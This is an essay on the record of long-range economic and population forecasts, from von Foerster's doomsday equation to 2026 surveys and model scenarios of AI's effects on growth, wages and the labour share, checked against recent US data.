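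Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that human populations grow faster as they get larger, because people can communicate and so cooperate better against nature, which improves living conditions. They fitted a formula based on this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and it typically missed by only about 7 percent. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the final date, when population would become infinite, to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own extrapolation extended the record by only 4 percent.

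Von Foerster and his colleagues predicted doomsday for Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that von Foerster chose the day as a joke because it was his birthday.

The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with two World Bank series, *Population, Total for World* and *Population Growth for World*.

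| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Actual | Annual growth, formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The actual population stayed ahead of the formula until about 1994, but growth peaked in 1963 and fell below the formula's rate in 1975. For nearly 20 years after that, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula was doing well. "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", a 1987 item in *Science* on the equation, appeared when growth had been below the formula's rate for 12 years.

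The formula failed because people chose to have fewer children. For most of history, the population grew faster when living conditions improved. From the 1960s, birth rates fell while living conditions kept improving. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts today's global birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level. No estimate of world population up to 1958 reflected this structural break.

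Von Foerster would probably not have been surprised. His paper called for roughly halving the birth rate, and its forecast applied only if the population kept growing as it had before. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster's paper was partly a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data cannot predict systems that regulate themselves.

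The same change helped make labour scarce after Ricardo's time, because richer people stopped spending all their extra income on raising more children, who would become workers. AI could reverse it. A summary of Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes von Foerster's curve as a loop in which more people produce better technology and better technology supports more people. Slower population growth broke the loop, but AI might restore it by letting money buy researchers. That would be a reason to take explosive growth seriously again, though the old curve would not help predict when it would happen. Hanson's growth modes, also fitted to a very long record, pointed to a jump around 2025 that did not happen.

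### Horses and the 47 percent

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief expected people's role as the most important input to production to shrink, just as tractors had first reduced and then ended the role of horses on farms.

Leontief's forecast has not come true so far, since about 60 percent more Americans have jobs now than in 1983. But he gave no date, so nobody can say that it has failed. *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (Keyfitz, 1982) describes a similar difficulty with Marx and Weber, whose readers must first decide which of their statements count as forecasts. Population forecasts are much easier to judge. Keyfitz had compared 1,000 of them with later counts and found ample room for improvement.

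The history of horses is more troubling than Leontief's critics usually allow. In 2015 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out that the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways and the telegraph spread. Trains needed horses to bring goods to and from the stations. An economist in 1900 could have cited 60 years of data to show that machines create work for horses. By 1960, after the arrival of cars and tractors, the number of animals had fallen by nearly 90 percent. A long record of machines creating work for a group can therefore end within a few decades. This doesn't show that the same will happen to people, who, unlike horses, can own property, vote and hire one another.

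Thirty years after Leontief, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published a forecast with much more precise numbers. They asked machine-learning experts to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgements and on official descriptions of the work, and applied it to 702 occupations. They classed 47 percent of American jobs as high risk, meaning the model gave them more than a 70 percent chance of being automatable, perhaps within a decade or two.

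American employers have since added more than 20 million jobs. This does not contradict Frey and Osborne, who estimated what computers might be able to do and explicitly declined to estimate how many jobs would disappear. Many readers mistook their conditional forecast for an unconditional one. Their estimate of the share of jobs at risk also depended on treating each occupation as a unit, although a bookkeeper who also deals with customers, for example, is harder to replace than the job title suggests. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the separate tasks that individual workers do and put only 9 percent of American jobs at high risk.

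Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has held up worse than their estimate of the total number of jobs that computers could do. They treated creativity as one of the main obstacles to automation, so their model rated writers, graphic designers and software developers as very safe. Language models and image generators began doing that kind of work early, while taxi drivers, whom the model rated as highly exposed, mostly still have jobs. The error came from the experts' input about which tasks would be hard to automate. The total may never be proved right or wrong, since no statistical agency counts the jobs a computer could do.

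### When the average moves

In the 1990s, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry examined why economic forecasts sometimes fail badly. They concluded that the main cause of large, persistent errors is a shift in the average around which the data move. Choosing the wrong variables, estimating their effects imprecisely or starting from poor data can also cause errors, but these matter less in such failures.

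Suppose growth averages 2 percent a year, and half of any departure from the average carries over into the next year. After a year of 4 percent growth, the best forecast is 3 percent. Now suppose the average jumps to 10 percent but the forecaster keeps using the old model.

| Years after the jump | Actual growth | Model's forecast | Forecast of "same as last year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 2% |
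| 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 9% | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 5.5% | 9% |

The model's forecast is 4 percentage points too low every year because it always predicts a return toward 2 percent growth. Other changes cause much smaller errors. If the average stayed at 2 percent but nine tenths of a departure from it carried over to the next year, instead of half, the forecast would be off by 0.4 points after a year of 3 percent growth and would have no error after a year of 2 percent growth.

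The forecasts in the last column are more accurate because the crude rule does not assume that growth will return to an average. Clements and Hendry used this to explain why simple methods often beat careful models in forecasting competitions. For example, assuming in 1990 that the population would keep growing at that year's rate would have given a forecast of 7.5 billion people for 2010. Von Foerster's forecast was 10.9 billion, and the actual population was 7.0 billion.

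This remedy works only after the average has changed. In the year before the jump, both methods predict 2 percent growth, which would make the economy 1.8 times as large in 30 years, but it would actually become about 16 times as large. To predict the jump, a forecaster needs to know what might cause it.

### Would better forecasters help?

AI may soon provide much better forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP reported that no AI had won it before.

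Such contests use questions that resolve soon, so organisers can score many forecasts. A high score is good evidence that a system can find relevant information, weigh it and assign sensible probabilities. Those skills would help people notice a structural break sooner. A good forecaster watching population growth in the late 1970s could have spotted the problem with von Foerster's formula well before the total population fell below its predictions. AI forecasters can also update thousands of forecasts every day, which no panel of experts could do.

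A contest provides much less evidence about who can foresee a major economic break, because few breaks occur while it runs. Suppose the true chance of a break is 2 percent a year, and one forecaster says 2 percent every year while another says 0.5 percent. On average, it would take about 230 years of results to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. Asking about many countries at once would not help much if AI caused the same break in all of them.

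Imas recommends prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a combined forecast, because individual economists have predicted so poorly. These markets can also be unreliable for distant events. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 in 30 years if an event happens. A trader who knows that the event has a 60 percent chance of happening would expect to earn 20 percent in total by buying the contract, or about 0.6 percent a year. Unless the stake also earns interest, the trader would do better buying a government bond, so the wrong price would remain.

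The best evidence that skill can improve long-range forecasts comes from von Foerster's contemporaries. In 1958, United Nations demographers projected a world population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, which was within 2 percent of the actual number, while von Foerster's formula was 12 percent too high. The demographers worked from assumptions about births and deaths, and they had a precedent to draw on because birth rates had already fallen in countries that industrialised early.

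No country has had AGI yet, so AI forecasters would lack a direct precedent, just as human forecasters do. The closest precedents are single occupations that machines took over completely. Imas mentioned American telephone operators, whose work companies automated between 1920 and 1940, although the technology already existed in 1920. Most of the operators found other work, but it usually paid less. Their experience is useful evidence of how quickly automation spreads and how it affects pay, but they could find other jobs because the rest of the economy still needed people.

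## Where today's forecasters disagree and what the data show

Many current forecasts about AI give figures for 2030, so it will soon be possible to check them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected some of the most detailed ones by surveying 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts the team contacted finished it. The team later excluded some of them. Only two economists in the final sample came from the group the team had classed as well known.

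Respondents first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. The scenarios cover what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all programming jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47% |
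| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; helping in any home or factory | 14% |

They then forecast the economy, first overall and then assuming each scenario happened. The median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5 percent a year in every expert group, a little above the 2 percent or so that most official and private forecasters expect. The table gives the medians for 2050.

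| Group | Growth, overall | Growth after rapid AI progress | Labour force participation after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent in January 2025, and economists expect it to fall to 59.2 percent by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, largely because the population is ageing. They expect rapid progress to lower it by another 4.2 points, or about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. Yet they expect unemployment of only 6 percent in that case. The two forecasts are compatible because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed.

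Economists' reasons for expecting so little change included slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, reports that some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure. They pointed out that it is unclear whether production in space would count towards it.

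The public and economists made similar forecasts but differed on policy. For example, 57 percent of the public supported a government job guarantee, but only 14 percent of economists did.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues tested this claim with a variance decomposition, which splits the spread in a set of forecasts into its sources.

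Suppose Ann thinks rapid AI progress would bring growth of 5 percent and Bob thinks it would bring 3 percent. They disagree about AI's effect on growth. If they both expect 4 percent, but Ann puts the chance of rapid progress at 40 percent and Bob at 5 percent, they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Each may also be unsure about both the effect and the likelihood, which adds to the spread even where they agree. The table shows how much each source contributes to the spread in economists' growth forecasts.

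| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% | 75% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16% | 19% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 5% | 5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Economists disagree far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about when it will arrive. Disagreement about these effects accounts for 40 percent of the spread in forecasts of labour force participation in 2050. Most of the spread in growth forecasts, however, comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

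The last row is small partly because economists expect similar growth in every scenario. Suppose one economist puts the chance of rapid AI progress at 5 percent and another at 25 percent, and both expect growth of 3.3 percent with rapid progress and 2.3 percent without it. Their overall forecasts would differ by only 0.2 percentage points. If both instead expected 15 percent growth with rapid progress, the same disagreement about its likelihood would make their forecasts differ by 2.5 points. Cunningham could still be right about people who expect AI to transform the economy, because few of them took part in the survey.

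The scenarios are also broad, so two people who both assume rapid progress may picture quite different robots, and the decomposition would count that difference as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

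### Are the rapid-progress forecasts too low?

Cunningham objects that the experts expect rapid progress to add only about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, compared with slow progress. In the rapid scenario, he argues, AI comes close to his own definition of AGI by 2030, with 20 more years of progress to follow. Some people defended the forecasts by saying that AGI might either raise or lower GDP. Cunningham replies that respondents who believed this would have given a lower worst case for rapid progress, but they gave a higher one. For growth up to 2030, the median of the economists' 10th-percentile forecasts was 1.2 percent with rapid progress and 1.0 percent overall.

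The forecast's extra 1.5 percent of growth a year would make the economy 35 percent larger after 20 years than it would otherwise be. Under Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula, with their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by the same amount if machines became infinitely productive at tasks worth half of GDP and did nothing for the other half. That is a large share of the economy for AI to leave unaffected if it surpasses people at most tasks and does them as cheaply.

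Slow adoption could explain some of the gap, and respondents were told to consider regulation and other obstacles. But Cunningham seems right that the medians are low for the scenario as written. Karger and colleagues themselves suggest that respondents may have relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

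Surveys show what experts expect but not which assumptions would produce a given growth rate. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a model to turn assumptions about AI into paths for the US economy until 2030. They built the model at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios.

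| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
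| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model starts from the same kind of multiplication that Acemoglu used. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the work people do, and firms use it for 40 percent of that. The gain is 0.45 in logarithms, which means that output per worker rises by 57 percent or costs fall by 36 percent. With a labour share of 60 percent, total factor productivity rises by roughly

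0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3.2%

GDP rises by more than this because AI makes capital more profitable, so people invest more.

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. AI does 30 percent of people's former work and replaces the worker in nine cases out of ten, so machines take over 27 percent of that work. If buyers kept spending the same amount on every task, this would reduce the labour share to 44 percent. But automated tasks become cheaper, and because tasks are gross complements in the model, buyers spend relatively more on the work people still do, which would raise the share to 49 percent. The final share is lower because investors have not yet built as many machines as firms want by 2030, so owners can charge more for the ones that exist.

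Total labour income is then almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because 45 percent of the larger economy is about as much as 60 percent of the smaller one. Nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital. In management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers, wages are 11.5 percent lower than without AI and almost 18 percent of workers are unemployed. Wages in all other jobs, such as construction and care, are 34 percent higher.

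These wage forecasts depend heavily on how quickly investors can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9 percent lower than it would be without AI if capital grows slowly, and 30 percent higher if investors can supply any amount at the usual return. Unemployment depends on how readily wages adjust. If office wages could fall freely, they would drop by 42 percent, but only 2.6 percent of office workers would be out of work.

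The model can also produce what Molly Kinder calls a "messy middle", in which AI displaces many people without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Patel raised this idea on his podcast, and Trammell thought it possible but unlikely, because technology that could automate so many jobs would probably also make the economy grow fast. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's technology with the extreme scenario's effects on workers and a slow supply of capital. GDP then rises by 7 percent, and compensating office workers would take 84 percent of the gain. Every assumption lies within the ranges they consider, so the messy middle deserves more attention than Trammell gave it.

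The model leaves out robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. In it, AI speeds up research only slightly. This raises labour productivity by less than 1 percent even in the extreme scenario, which Korinek and colleagues describe as probably too low. The model also omits the way job losses can reduce spending and so cause further job losses. In her post for the Bennett School of Public Policy, Coyle criticised economists for neglecting demand and used these scenarios as her example.

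### Comparing the two sets of forecasts

The 15.4 percent in the extreme scenario is growth over a single year. Growth in that scenario averages about 7 percent a year over the six years from 2024, still roughly twice what economists in the survey expected up to 2030 if AI progress was rapid.

The amount of AI use explains little of this difference. Economists who assumed rapid progress expected generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030, not far below the 30 percent of work that AI does in the extreme scenario. They also expected total factor productivity to grow by 2 percent a year, about a point faster than Korinek and colleagues assume it would without AI. Putting both figures into the formula above gives a gain of about 42 percent on each task, close to what companies and researchers have measured in recent trials. In effect, these economists assumed that AI would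 become far more widely used but not much more useful per task, whereas in the extreme scenario the gain per task more than doubles.

The public's answers also depend on the question. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median member of the public predicted growth of 2.4 percent a year up to 2030. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They ran each person's answers through the model, and the median result was that GDP in 2030 would be 8.6 percent higher than without AI, which implies average growth of about 3.4 percent a year. The higher figure may reflect AI's improvement between the two surveys, but people may also find it easier to imagine capable AI than fast economic growth.

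### Starting beliefs

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Coey attributes most of the divide to weak links, which economists take much more seriously than AI researchers do. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs (2026) emphasises disagreement about the pace of progress and the barriers to adoption.

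Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the disagreement may really stem from what people believed before they considered AI. Its author, who doubts that AGI would bring a radical break in history, observes that neither side has persuaded the other despite years of argument. The two groups remained far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground.

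Two forecasters can both reason well from the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose an economist who has studied two centuries of steady growth thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a growth explosion, while a technologist who has watched computers improve thinks the chance is 30 percent. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. The economist should move to about 5 percent and the technologist to about 68 percent, which widens the gap between them from 29 to about 63 percentage points.

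The survey offers some support for this explanation, since economists often cited historical growth rates when giving their reasons. It doesn't show whose starting point is better.

### What the 2026 data show

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). This is well above the 2.5 percent in the survey and close to the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. But the rate covers a single quarter, in which the economy grew by about 1 percent, whereas the survey forecasts are five-year averages.

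Productivity is a better test because it responds less to how many people are working. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. In the survey, economists expected productivity growth up to 2030 to average 2.0 percent with slow AI progress, 2.5 percent with moderate progress and 3.2 percent with rapid progress. So far, productivity growth looks most like the slow scenario.

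Output can rise before AI makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as investment. The size of this effect is unclear because America imports much of the equipment. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025, while economists at Goldman Sachs argued that imports cancelled out the contribution. An investment boom like this can end or continue for some time whether or not AI succeeds.

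Employment has changed in the direction that Korinek and colleagues' model predicts. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs. But the decline began when few companies used AI for much, so AI is unlikely to explain all of it.

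Studies of young workers are also hard to interpret. In one cited by Karger and colleagues, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but the decline was no larger at firms that had adopted AI. If AI were already replacing large numbers of workers and pay could adjust, wages in exposed industries should have fallen, but they have not.

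Labour force participation had fallen to about 62 percent by February 2026. The economists' median forecast for the beginning of 2030 was 61 percent, so more than a third of the expected five-year decline happened in about a year. Ageing and lower immigration could explain this even if AI had no effect.

### Why there are several labour shares

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (GDI), the total income earned from production in the country. If this continues, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half, according to the International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026).

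Someone who compared this figure with the 60 percent in Korinek and colleagues' model might conclude that the labour share had already fallen most of the way to the extreme scenario. But the two numbers measure different things. Suppose an economy has a total income of 100, divided as follows:

| Income | Amount |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 50 |
| Self-employed people's income | 8, of which 5 is for their work |
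| Taxes on production and imports | 7 |
| Profits, rent, interest and wear and tear | 35 |

In this example, employees' pay is 50 percent of GDI. Adding what the self-employed earn from their work brings labour's share to 55 percent. Excluding taxes, which are 7 percent of GDI and go to neither workers nor owners, raises it to 55/93, or 59 percent. Karger and colleagues start from a labour share of 55.5 percent in 2025, so the published figures differ by about as much as these do.

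Only a change within one series is informative, and even that can mislead. Higher tariffs, for example, could reduce employees' share of GDI even if machines had replaced no one. On Patel's podcast, Imas mentioned research by Atkinson suggesting that the American labour share has not fallen over recent decades when measured with constant methods. The record low is still worth watching, because the share would fall in much the same way if automation were spreading.

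### Signs that would separate the positions

The 2026 data could not have settled the disagreement, because all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios begin at the same point and almost all of the difference between them arises after 2027. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work.

In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two should show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. Researchers can measure each of these separately, as well as how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. About 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. A year later the share was a quarter, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The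 productivity gain per task would be more revealing than adoption, since economists' forecasts seem to assume that it will hardly rise.

When capital's share is measured along a product's whole supply chain, as Trammell illustrated with a cup of coffee, it can be well below 100 percent even if the factory that makes the product has no workers. If the factory adds $40 of the product's $100 value, and its suppliers pay half of the other $60 to workers, capital's share is 70 percent. The share for American computers and electronics is still about half, which led Trammell to say on the podcast that, in a sense, nothing has yet been completely automated.

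If capital's share approached 100 percent for energy, chips and machinery, people would no longer limit their production, and the case for moderate growth would lose its main argument. If the share stayed near 50 percent while AI kept improving, the weak-links argument would look much stronger. But profits can distort the measure. A chip company that doubled its profit margin would raise capital's share while employing as many people as before.

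**Long-term interest rates.** The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that interest rates would rise if investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be richer demand a higher return before they save, as in Hanson's growth model. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save, so high rates could reflect either belief.

In a simple version of the theory, the interest rate after inflation equals people's impatience plus the expected growth of consumption. Suppose impatience is 1 percent, and consumption will either grow by 2 percent a year for 30 years or jump to 15 percent growth halfway through. The rate on a 30-year bond then depends on how likely investors think the jump is:

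| Probability of the jump | 30-year interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 9.5% |

A one in ten chance of explosive growth hardly affects interest rates, because savers care most about having money if that growth doesn't happen and they are still relatively poor. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth, but weak evidence that they rule it out. Rates can also rise because governments borrow more or companies compete for money to build data centres, and they can fall if workers who fear for their jobs save more.

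Korinek and colleagues do not yet include this link between growth and interest. In their extreme scenario, the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent while the economy grows by 15 percent. They expect that adding the link could raise the return substantially.

**Spending on new automated goods.** Trammell forecasts that automated goods will crowd out human services. That forecast would gain support if households spent a rising share of their income on products that had not existed ten years earlier and needed almost no labour. A rising share spent on nurses, teachers and restaurants would instead support Imas's forecast. Testing this requires statistics that separate a doctor's time from the software and equipment the doctor uses, and that record new products soon after they appear.

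Existing data fall well short of this. According to Imas, even O*NET, the official American database of what each job involves, is rarely updated and of very poor quality. Household surveys would also miss anything that AI systems bought for themselves. If Kulveit is right about where AI could lead, the first sign might be income that statisticians can trace to a company or foundation but not to any person.
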